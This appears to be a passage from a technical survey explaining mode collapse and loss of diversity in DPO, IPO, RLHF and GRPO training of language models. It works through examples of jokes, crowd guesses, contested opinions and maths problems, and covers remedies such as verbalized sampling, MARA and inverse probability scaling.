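Whether a model collapsed depended strongly on the loss. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B trained on a general set of preference pairs. The second column gives the estimated gap between preferred and rejected answers, in log probability per token, at which the loss almost stops pushing them apart. SimPO is a variant of DPO that averages over tokens and uses no reference model.

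| Loss | Gap per token | Degenerate samples, usual training | Degenerate samples, three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 42 | 99% | 99% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 2.4 | 0.7% | 80% |
| Standard DPO | 0.3 | 3% | 1% |

Standard DPO adds up log probabilities over the whole answer, so a small gap at each token is enough. The per-token loss collapsed even with a reference model, so the reference model is not what protects standard DPO. Li and colleagues also prevented collapse under the per-token loss by excluding the shared vector from the loss and penalising its growth. This worked in all four base models they tried and only slightly reduced ranking accuracy.

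Repeating "textt" is a different failure from repeating a good pun, and the experiments don't show that a shared vector causes the pun. However, they show that a preference loss can give good results on held-out comparisons while the distribution of answers degrades badly. Across 17 training runs, the models that ranked new pairs best tended to write the answers that a separate reward model scored lowest.

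### Asking for five jokes and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no further training. It changes the request from "Tell me a joke about coffee" to something like "Generate five jokes about coffee with their probabilities". A program can then use all five jokes or draw one according to the stated probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives its most likely response to any prompt, but which response is most likely depends on the prompt. If the prompt asks for one joke, the response is the standard joke. If it asks for a list, the response is a list of different jokes, from which a program can pick one with equal probability. If the prompt also asks for probabilities, the model could list jokes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and drawing from the list with those probabilities would reproduce the reference distribution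 exactly. Their proof that this is possible assumes that the model states accurate probabilities. If each stated probability is wrong by up to 0.1, so is each probability in the resulting draws.

In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary requests. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. After DPO, Tulu 3's poems had 66.8 per cent of the base model's variety with verbalized sampling, compared with 23.8 per cent with ordinary requests. Answers to factual questions were about as accurate as before.

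The probabilities add more to a plain list on some tasks than on others. The table gives people's ratings of how different two outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list accounted for more than 90 per cent of the gain. A model that has just written a joke about coffee in a list can see it and write a different one, but it can't see its earlier jokes when each is requested separately. For poems and stories, most of the gain came only when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

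Zhang and colleagues say the method recovers the distribution the model learned in pretraining. In their most direct test, they asked models to name all the US states with probabilities. They averaged the probabilities over ten trials and compared them with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of about 900 million web documents. The KL divergence was 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, against 0.44 for a plain list, which gives every state the same weight. Ordinary requests did far worse, because the models kept naming a few states such as California and Texas.

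The researchers call this a proof of concept, and a model could also do well by knowing which states are large and famous. RedPajama stands in for training data that the companies have not published, and how often a state appears on the web is not the same as how often a base model would name it when asked. The tuned model generates the stated probabilities as new text in response to a new question, and the procedure never looks up what the base model would have said.

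Comparisons with surveys have the same ambiguity. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe how Americans had answered 100 opinion questions. Its descriptions differed from the real results by an average total variation distance of 0.22, compared with 0.46 when it played individual respondents one at a time. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models come closer to human behaviour when they state a distribution than when researchers sample from them repeatedly. Both results show that the models contain some information about how people answer, but neither compares the stated probabilities with those of the model's own base version.

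In the coin example, a tuned model that states 50 per cent for each side of a fair coin is right about the coin but wrong about its base model, which leans towards heads. Jokes have no such true probability, so a stated probability of 0.2 is hard to check without access to the base model. Users can also ask for jokes with probabilities below 0.1, and lowering that limit generally increases variety. This is a practical way to get unusual jokes, but it deliberately departs from the base model's proportions.

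Small models may be unable to use the method. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tested it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 target distributions. With the published prompt, the model gave every outcome a probability of zero for 46 targets, and for another 14 it listed only outcomes that the target did not allow. The best version of the prompt reduced sampling error by only 12 per cent.

A user who samples a tuned model enough times can get some variety without a special prompt. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) analysed about 1.1 million poems from 16 open models and found that models which usually repeat themselves sometimes write novel poems. For rare or unusual requests, their variety approached that of human poets. This fits a sharpened distribution, since raising probabilities to a power makes unlikely answers rarer without eliminating them. In the illustration with an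 exponent of 6.7, a user would get joke C about once in 480 requests.

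## A numerical guess and a contested opinion judged in pairs

Developers also use preference optimisation on questions that have right answers. Suppose a model guesses the size of the crowd and raters judge its guesses. The model has the forecaster's predictive distribution, with probability 0.4 on 10 people, 0.35 on 20 and 0.25 on 60. Which summary of this distribution the model learns to give depends on how the raters judge, because the KL-penalised objective doesn't specify the mean, the median or any other summary.

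### Scoring a guess and choosing between two

Suppose first that raters learn the true number and then score each guess. Over many such questions, 10 has the best average score if they reward only exact hits, and 26 does if they subtract points for the squared error. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a reward model fitted to scores by least squares learns these averages. Training therefore favours the mode under exact-hit scoring and the mean under squared-error scoring.

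Developers more often ask raters to choose between two answers. If the raters know the truth and choose the closer guess, 20 beats 10 whenever the crowd was 20 or 60, which is 60 per cent of the time. It beats both 26 and 60 whenever the crowd was 10 or 20, which is 75 per cent of the time. No other number does better against 20. Any higher guess loses when the crowd was 20 or less, and any lower guess loses when the crowd was 20 or more. Each of these happens more than half the time because 20 is the median.

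The economist Duncan Black used the same argument in 1948 for what became the median voter theorem. If every voter has a favourite point on a line and votes for the closer of two proposals, no proposal can defeat the median voter's favourite. In the crowd example, the possible true numbers take the place of the voters, with 40 per cent of the votes at 10, 35 per cent at 20 and 25 per cent at 60. Voting theorists call an option a Condorcet winner if it beats every other option by a majority.

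Raters who care about squared error make the same choices as raters who care about absolute error, because the closer guess has the smaller error on both measures. Nobody can tell from their choices that 26 would suit one group and 20 the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when something that affects the judgements is missing from the data, such as the true number here, no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average value from choices alone. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The few who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it, but each of their choices counts no more than anyone else's.

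The result changes again if raters judge before they learn the truth. A rater who shares the forecaster's beliefs then chooses the guess with the lower expected loss, so one who cares about squared error prefers 26 to 20 every time. Real raters may also prefer familiar text or confident wording, whatever the number.

### From choices to rewards

Developers usually turn choices into rewards by fitting the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, the odds of choosing answer a over answer b are e^r(a) to e^r(b), where r is the reward, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. In the crowd example, 20 beats 10 by odds of 1.5 to 1, and 10 beats 60 by 3 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model therefore implies that 20 beats 60 by 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 75 per cent. No set of rewards fits all three comparisons, so the fitted rewards can only approximate them.

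The fitting method determines the compromise. Let p(a, b) be the share of raters who choose a over b, and suppose that developers compare all pairs equally often. Setting the derivative of the log loss with respect to r(a) to zero gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b),

where σ(r(a) − r(b)) is the fitted probability that a rater chooses a over b. Both sums run over every answer b, with a counted as tying with itself. The right-hand side is a's total win rate. The left-hand side increases with r(a), so an answer with a higher average win rate always gets a higher reward. This average is known in voting theory as the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry rewards rank answers by it.

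For the guesses 10, 20 and 60, the average win rates against the other two are 0.575, 0.675 and 0.25. The fitted rewards are about 0.96, 1.25 and 0, and only their differences matter. If the reference model has the forecaster's probabilities and β is 0.1, the optimal model answers 20 about 94 per cent of the time.

An average win rate, unlike the result of a direct contest between 10 and 20, depends on which other guesses the raters saw. The table shows what happens when the developers add 26, or add 5, a guess that is never right.

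| Guesses compared | Win rate of 5 | of 10 | of 20 | of 26 | of 60 | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 60 | – | 0.58 | 0.68 | – | 0.25 | 20 |
| 10, 20, 26, 60 | – | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 5, 10, 20, 60 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.65 | – | 0.25 | 10 |
| 5, 10, 20, 26, 60 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 20 |

Adding 5 moves the highest reward from 20 to 10, although raters still prefer 20 to 10 in 60 per cent of direct comparisons. This happens because raters always prefer 10 to 5, since 10 is closer to every possible truth, but prefer 5 to 20 whenever the crowd was 10. Adding 26 as well moves the highest reward back to 20.

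The ranking also depends on how often each guess appears. Developers usually draw the answers for comparison from a model, and the fitted reward then ranks each answer by its win rate against a typical draw. If 10, 20 and 60 keep their relative frequencies, 10 overtakes 20 once more than about 16 per cent of the draws are 5. How often a model makes one bad guess can therefore determine which of two better guesses it learns to give. DPO has the same weakness. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, provided that some finite set of rewards fits the choices best.

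In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study the effect of sampling in identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses the average win rate itself as the reward. They prove that for some sets of preferences, the choice of sampling can put the best answer in any position except last. Sampling can't change the order if preferences are "strongly transitive", meaning that if a ranks above b and b above c, a beats c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c. The guesses 10, 20 and 60 meet this condition, so 20 stays first however often each appears. Adding 5 breaks the condition, because 10 always beats 5 but 20 beats it only 60 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues also prove that some way of sampling always puts a Condorcet winner first, but finding it requires knowing the preferences that the developers are trying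 to learn.

Rankings can reverse more easily when raters choose from longer lists. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give the example of four answers to whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, a short one from GPT-3.5 and three more informative ones from GPT-4. If 70 per cent of raters prefer the informative style but split evenly among its three examples, each of those gets about 23 per cent of the choices and the short answer gets 30. A reward model that treats the four as unrelated options then gives the short answer the highest reward. Xu and colleagues found this reversal on new answers too, even when a large majority of raters preferred GPT-4's. The problem is much smaller when raters compare only two answers at a time.

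### A question on which people split 60/40

An opinion has no true number for raters to learn. Suppose 60 per cent of people would answer "yes" when asked whether cities should ban cars from their centres, and 40 per cent would answer "no". If each rater chooses the answer that matches their own view, the fitted reward is higher for "yes" than for "no" by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. At the KL-penalised optimum, the odds of "yes" are the reference model's odds multiplied by 1.5^(1/β). The table gives the resulting probability of "yes".

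| Reference model's probability of "yes" | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.983 | 0.9997 |
| 0.20 | 0.273 | 0.935 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.368 | 0.971 |

The reward model in this example reproduces the 60/40 split exactly, but the trained model does so only in the first cell, where β is 1 and the reference model is evenly divided. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the model almost entirely ignores one side. Without any penalty, even a 51/49 split among raters produces it. A strong penalty doesn't protect the minority view either if the reference model is already one-sided, and in the bottom row with β at 1, the majority view nearly disappears instead.

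Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the reference model. They drew two responses to each prompt from Llama 2 7B and compared their probabilities. One response was usually far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length cause this gap, because each extra token lowers a response's probability. The measurement is therefore weak evidence about opinions. A model might argue for each side half the time and still give two particular essays very different probabilities.

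Training in several rounds has the same effect as lowering β if each round's model becomes the next round's reference. With an even starting reference and β at 1, the probability of "yes" is 0.6 after the first round and 0.983 after the tenth. Chen and colleagues prove that such loops can collapse onto the top answers. The loops can also oscillate without settling if preferences are circular, with a preferred to b, b to c and c to a.

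### When every recorded choice agrees

DPO has a further problem when all the raters in the data choose the same answer. When a rater chooses a over b, the loss is −log σ(βh), where h is how much training has raised the log probability of a, minus how much it has raised that of b. If some raters chose b, their choices add a term that grows with h, so the total loss has a minimum at a finite h, which is where βh = 0.405 in the 60/40 example. If nobody chose b, the loss keeps falling as h grows. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the optimal model then gives b a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

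The data can be unanimous even when people disagree. If three randomly chosen raters judge the question about cars, they all agree 28 per cent of the time, and with only one rater the data are always unanimous. This affects RLHF less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the rewards finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model.

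Their experiments used three possible answers and no language model. They recorded one choice for each pair, with one answer winning both of its comparisons, and DPO gave that answer all the probability at every β they tried. A language model that learns from many similar questions can't fit each pair so freely, since raters will have favored one kind of answer on some questions and the other kind on others. Developers also stop training long before h becomes infinite. The argument therefore shows that the penalty doesn't limit how much probability one answer can get, but not how much a real model will give it.

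Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose IPO as a remedy. It replaces the DPO loss with (h − 1/(2β))², which is smallest at a finite h even when every rater agrees. The table compares the two optimal models for β = 0.1 and an evenly divided reference model.

| Raters who choose "yes" | Probability of "yes" under RLHF or DPO | Under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.599 | 0.525 |
| 60% | 0.983 | 0.731 |
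| 75% | 0.99998 | 0.924 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.993 |

IPO is much less extreme for divided opinions, but it doesn't reproduce the raters' split. It would match a 60/40 split at a β of about 0.25 and a 90/10 split at about 0.18, so no single β matches both. Its penalty also gives limited protection outside the preference data. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that language models trained with DPO or IPO on conversations became significantly worse at unrelated tests of common sense and mathematics. A method with a separate penalty for moving away from the reference model avoided the decline.

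### Collapse measured on opinions

Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability of more than 99 per cent. Researchers can't tell from finished models which part of training caused this, so later researchers have varied the preference data.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes, and trained one reward model on their combined choices. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted the first group's choices with 67 per cent accuracy and the second group's with 70 per cent. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72 per cent for that group and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing. A reward model can therefore underrepresent a minority view before reinforcement learning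 begins.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, examined the effect in trained models. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each of six value dimensions, they trained separate models towards each side and tested them on new questions.

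In their RLHF experiments with Llama 3.1, they also varied how consistently the preference data favoured one side. In the 75/25 version, the data favoured the target side on three quarters of the training questions and the other side on the rest. The table gives the share of new questions on which the trained model assigned a higher probability to the target side's answer. The untrained model averages 50 per cent because the experiment trains towards both sides of every dimension.

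| Preference data | Strongest KL penalty (β = 0.2) | Weakest KL penalty (β = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| All for the target side | 52% | 92% |
| 75/25 | 58% | 93% |
| 55/45 | 47% | 70% |

With a weak penalty, a 75/25 split had the same effect as unanimity because the reward model scored the majority's choice higher on most questions, including new ones, so its rewards reflected hardly any of the disagreement. With a 55/45 split, the reward model learned much smaller differences in reward, and the shift was weaker.

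A question counts the same in these percentages whether the model gives the target answer 51 or 99 per cent of the probability, so they measure how common a lean is across questions, not how strong it is. In many of the RLHF models, the two answer labels also had less than 40 per cent of the probability between them, and the comparison ignores the rest. But the models' written answers moved in the same direction. When the data were unanimous, their average score rose from 4.42 with the strongest penalty to 6.16 with the weakest, on a scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the target side.

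A one-sided default is not necessarily a fault if users can override it, as when a cooking assistant stops suggesting meat to someone who says they are vegan. Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training also made models less able to follow such instructions. Llama 3.1 could take either side when told to on 88 per cent of the multiple-choice questions before supervised fine-tuning, but on only 0.9 per cent afterwards. RLHF and DPO also reduced the figure, and reduced it more when the penalty was weaker. The loss was smaller when models wrote answers in their own words. When told to argue for the side they had been trained against, the fine-tuned models scored 5.12 on average, compared with 6.28 before fine-tuning, where 7 means full compliance.

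### Remedies and what they cost

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety. Training then maximises the average of r(y) − log π(y), and the optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r(y). For the question about cars, this gives 60/40 whatever probabilities the reference model assigns. But without a reference model, nothing keeps the output close to ordinary language. After preference matching, the small model OPT-1.3B had difficulty producing natural sentences, and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to a model, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF.

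They therefore limited the new term to text that the reference model finds reasonably likely, and kept the usual penalty for everything else. This version reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, though both models remained well short of a match. Preference matching also applies to wordings rather than views, so if "no" and "no, they shouldn't" both have a reward 0.405 below that of "yes", the optimal model outputs "yes" only 43 per cent of the time.

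Chakraborty and colleagues sort raters into groups by their choices, fit a reward model to each group, and train the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. In one test, GPT-4 judged the result better than the original model 57.5 per cent of the time by the first group's preferences and 60 per cent by the second's. With a single reward model and ten times as many raters from the first group, the figures were 55 and 45 per cent. The method works well when some answer can please both groups, such as a film review that is both positive and short. On a yes-or-no question where the groups disagree, the model that best meets this objective gives each answer half the time, whatever the groups' sizes, if both groups value their preferred answer equally and the penalty for departing from the original model is negligible. Developers must also choose the number of groups.

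Developers can also find out where raters disagree before deciding what to do about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each answer a range of possible rewards instead of one number. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the reward model labels to show which was which. The answer's text explained 89 per cent of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. Developers can use a low figure to detect a conflict that can't be seen from a single reward, but not to decide which side the model should take.

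Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose the balance of views directly. They add a penalty to the usual objective for departing from a target distribution, such as 60% "yes" and 40% "no". In the optimal model, the odds of each view are a weighted geometric average of the RLHF odds and the target odds. If RLHF alone would give "yes" a probability of 0.983, equal weights reduce it to 0.90, and a weight of 0.9 on the target reduces it to 0.68. Answers that express the same view keep their relative probabilities, so a well-written argument for "no" keeps its advantage over a poor one.

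The method needs one language model to identify prompts that involve the contested value and another to rate the view in each answer. To avoid drawing many answers to every prompt, Dierking and colleagues compare the target with the mix of views across all the relevant prompts. A model could therefore meet a 60/40 target by always answering "yes" to some questions and "no" to others. In two preliminary tests, the method moved the mix of views on one value closer to its target while the model learned to favour one side of a second value.

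They also found a less compute-intensive way to restore the ability to take either side. They fine-tuned the collapsed Llama 3.1 models on questions that asked only which of two answers expressed a given view. After a small number of updates, the models could again take either side when instructed on more than 90 per cent of new questions, while their default answers stayed mostly one-sided. These training questions were worded similarly to the test instructions, which may account for part of the recovery.

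## A mathematics problem rewarded only for the correct answer

Developers don't need raters when a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem and a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. A widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at each problem, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

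Suppose a model meets many problems that it can't tell apart. Answer A is right for 60 per cent of them and answer B for the other 40 per cent. If the model answers A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected reward is its probability of being right, which is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p. This is highest when p = 1, so the best policy is always to give the mode, A, as it was for the forecaster under exact-match loss. A model that samples A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent of the time is right only 52 per cent of the time, as with the bent coin.

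With a KL penalty, the optimal model sometimes answers B. By the formula derived for the coffee jokes, the optimal odds of A are the reference odds multiplied by exp((0.6 − 0.4)/β). If the reference model splits its answers 60/40 and β is 0.1, the odds are 1.5 × e², or about 11 to 1, so the model answers A 92 per cent of the time. At a β of 0.05 it answers A 99 per cent of the time, and at 0.01 it answers B about once in 700 million attempts. A is right for only 60 per cent of the problems, so the trained model's probability of answering A is much higher than the probability that A is correct.

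If the model learns to tell the problems apart, then with β at 0.1 the optimal model answers B more than 99.9 per cent of the time on a problem where B is right, because B earns 1 and A earns 0. The reward favours the mode only where the model remains uncertain after training.

### The ratio between two answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare any two answers at the penalised optimum:

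log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

If the reference model gives two answers the same probability, only a difference in reward can make one more likely than the other in the optimal model. With β at 0.001, a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. Answers with equal rewards keep their reference ratio, as the coffee jokes did, so if the reference model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another, the optimal model does too. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change the ratio between correct solutions.

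When the rarer answer has the higher reward, β determines which one the model prefers. In one simulation, an answer with a reward of 0.75 had a reference log probability of −4.05, and an answer with a reward of 1 had −5.95. The two are equally likely at the optimum when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As the formula predicts, the simulated model preferred the more common answer at a β of 0.15 and the higher-reward one at 0.10.

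The paper's title is stronger than its result for equal rewards. If the reference model divides its probability evenly between two correct solutions, so does the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. The objective fails that standard whenever the reference model already gives one of those answers a low probability, but the imbalance comes from the reference model and the objective only preserves it.

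### Why "reverse KL seeks modes" is a poor explanation

Many researchers have blamed lost variety on the direction of the KL divergence used as the penalty. The usual choice is the reverse KL, Σ π log(π/π_ref), which has a reputation for being mode-seeking, unlike the forward KL, Σ π_ref log(π_ref/π), which is reputed to cover the whole distribution.

These reputations come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. Suppose the target has two separate peaks and the fitted distribution must be a single bell curve. Minimising the reverse KL places the curve on one peak, because a wider curve would put probability in the gap, where the target has almost none. Minimising the forward KL stretches the curve over both peaks, because the forward KL is large when the curve gives very little probability to either peak.

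A language model can represent many peaks. If it is flexible enough to match the target exactly, both divergences are zero when it does, and the model keeps all of the target's peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. When a model this flexible ends up with one peak, either the target had only one or training did not reach the target.

They also show that using the forward KL as the penalty changes the target to βπ_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the 60/40 problems, this gives A a probability of 85 per cent when β is 0.1 and 98 per cent when it is 0.01. The shift towards the mode is weaker than with the reverse KL but still large, and equally rewarded answers again keep the ratio they had under π_ref.

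### Changing the rewards to keep several good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which changes the target by changing the rewards:

1. Sample a batch of answers and mark those with a reward above some threshold as good.
2. Choose the good answer to which the reference model gives the highest probability. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of each good answer y with r(z) + β log [π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)], and leave the other rewards alone.

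Putting the new reward into the formula for the optimum cancels π_ref(y), so every good answer gets the same probability. If the reference model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 and β is 0.1, the rarer one receives a bonus of 0.39.

In one test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Under ordinary training, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model was more likely to output. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and earned as much reward.

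The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks. For creative chat requests, MARA averaged 4.1 or 4.6 distinct answers, depending on the penalty, while two standard methods averaged 3.9 and 4.0. The standard errors were about 0.25. A measure of variety in meaning did not improve, but scores from a reward model not used in training rose from about 1.3 to 1.5 or 1.6. In drug design, MARA found 4 to 12 per cent more high-scoring molecules, but their structural variety changed little.

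MARA spreads probability over answers that the checker accepts, but it doesn't restore the model's uncertainty about which answer is right. It equalises the probability of individual strings, so an answer that the model can word in many ways still gets more probability in total.

### Collapse during training

The formula for the optimum can't fully explain the test with 1 and 2. Unless the base model already wrote 1 nearly every time, ordinary training made its answers more lopsided than they would be at the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) offers an explanation based on the path training takes.

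They study an idealised model that chooses directly among outcomes, and assume that training follows the exact gradient of expected reward. Let p(i) be the probability of outcome i, and let its advantage a(i) be its reward minus the model's current average reward. Then

d/dt log [p(i)/p(j)] = p(i)a(i) − p(j)a(j).

The probabilities appear on the right-hand side because the model produces common outcomes more often, so training reinforces them more often. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra with probability 0.3 and by geometry with probability 0.2, and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. The average reward is 0.5, so both correct solutions have an advantage of 0.5. The right-hand side is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, so algebra becomes more likely relative to geometry, although both earn the same reward. Solving the equations for this example gives the following shares.

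| Probability of the wrong answer | Algebra's share of correct solutions | Geometry's share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 1% | 83% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% |

The drift slows as errors become rare, because the advantages shrink towards zero. If the model had never made errors, the 60/40 split would not have changed.

A KL penalty changes where training ends. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and say that the penalty only opposes it, but their equation covers expected reward alone. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that if a standard form of penalised training converges, equally rewarded answers return to their initial probability ratio. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, note that the target distribution keeps this ratio even as the penalty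 weight β approaches zero.

The two results are therefore compatible. Without a penalty, every mixture of correct solutions earns the same reward, so the mixture the model ends up with depends on the path of training. A penalty makes only one mixture optimal, but the pull towards it may be very weak. In the example with β at 0.001, when the error rate is 1 per cent, a correct solution has an advantage of about 0.01. The penalty makes algebra less attractive than geometry by only about 0.001, so algebra's share keeps growing. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) observes that developers rarely train models to convergence. In the paper's small simulation with two equally rewarded regions, GRPO kept both whenever β was above zero.

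### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's share of the sampled group. If all eight attempts in a group are correct, six by algebra and two by geometry, each algebraic solution gets a reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each geometric one gets 1/0.25, or 4. The total reward for each method is then 8. In the idealised model, training converges to probabilities proportional to the original rewards.

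For the 60/40 problems, answers A and B earn average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, so the model would learn to answer A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. Scaling the reward therefore changes the trained model's output from the mode of its predictive distribution to a random draw from that distribution, and lowers accuracy from 60 to 52 per cent.

The researchers tested the method with Gemma 3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid answers. The table shows the share of valid answers each trained model found.

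| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 90% |
| Logical expressions | 10% | 61% |

These gains are large but depend on the settings. On the causal graphs, the scaled method found 18 to 44 per cent of the answers, depending on the group size and on a cap on the scaling. The method also needs a way to decide when two attempts count as the same outcome, which is easy for these puzzles and harder for essays.

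### One try and many

Repeated sampling shows what a model loses by concentrating on its mode. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table gives the average pass@k for the 60/40 problems.

| How the model answers | One try | Two tries | Five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
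| A 60% of the time, B 40% | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| A 92% of the time, B 8% (β = 0.1) | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Always A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same reversal in real models. Models trained with verifiable rewards did better on one try, but their base models did better when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. Lucky guesses did not seem to explain this, because for 24 of 25 hard school-level problems that a base model had occasionally answered correctly, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning.

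Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a base model's existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the first half of that conclusion. A small Qwen model learned to solve 29 school problems that its base version got wrong under greedy decoding. The base version solved all 29 when it was sampled 64 times on each problem.

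The reversal is less general than it first appeared. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one showed a statistically supported reversal, and that support disappeared after Yang corrected for the number of comparisons. Limits on answer length also distorted the results, because base models reached them more often. With a generous limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models gained 8 and 11 points with one try but lost about 2 points with 128 tries. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss.

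Those losses came from about 3 per cent of the problems, which the base model sometimes solved and the trained model never did. The trained model kept giving the same wrong answer to these problems, and half the time it was also the base model's most common wrong answer. Training greatly improved results on other problems of equal difficulty. For example, the base model solved two competition problems 14 times each in 128 tries. After training, one model solved the first problem 105 times but never solved the second.

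Yang also trained several versions of one base model. GRPO raised the average share of the most common answer from 51 per cent to between 83 and 85 per cent, and reduced the number of distinct answers per problem from 18 to about 4. Supervised fine-tuning raised that share only to 69 per cent. On 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 tries each, the GRPO models solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while the model trained with supervised fine-tuning solved 24 more.

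On a problem where the checker accepts only one answer, the penalised optimum always makes that answer more likely. Training can still lose rare correct answers, which Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes to small samples. If the model finds the right answer once in 100 attempts, a group of eight contains no correct attempt 92 per cent of the time. All eight then earn the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from them, while updates from easier problems continue to sharpen the model's distribution. Zhou switched off the reward on such problems and kept the model close to its base version there. This improved results with both one attempt and many, compared with ordinary GRPO.

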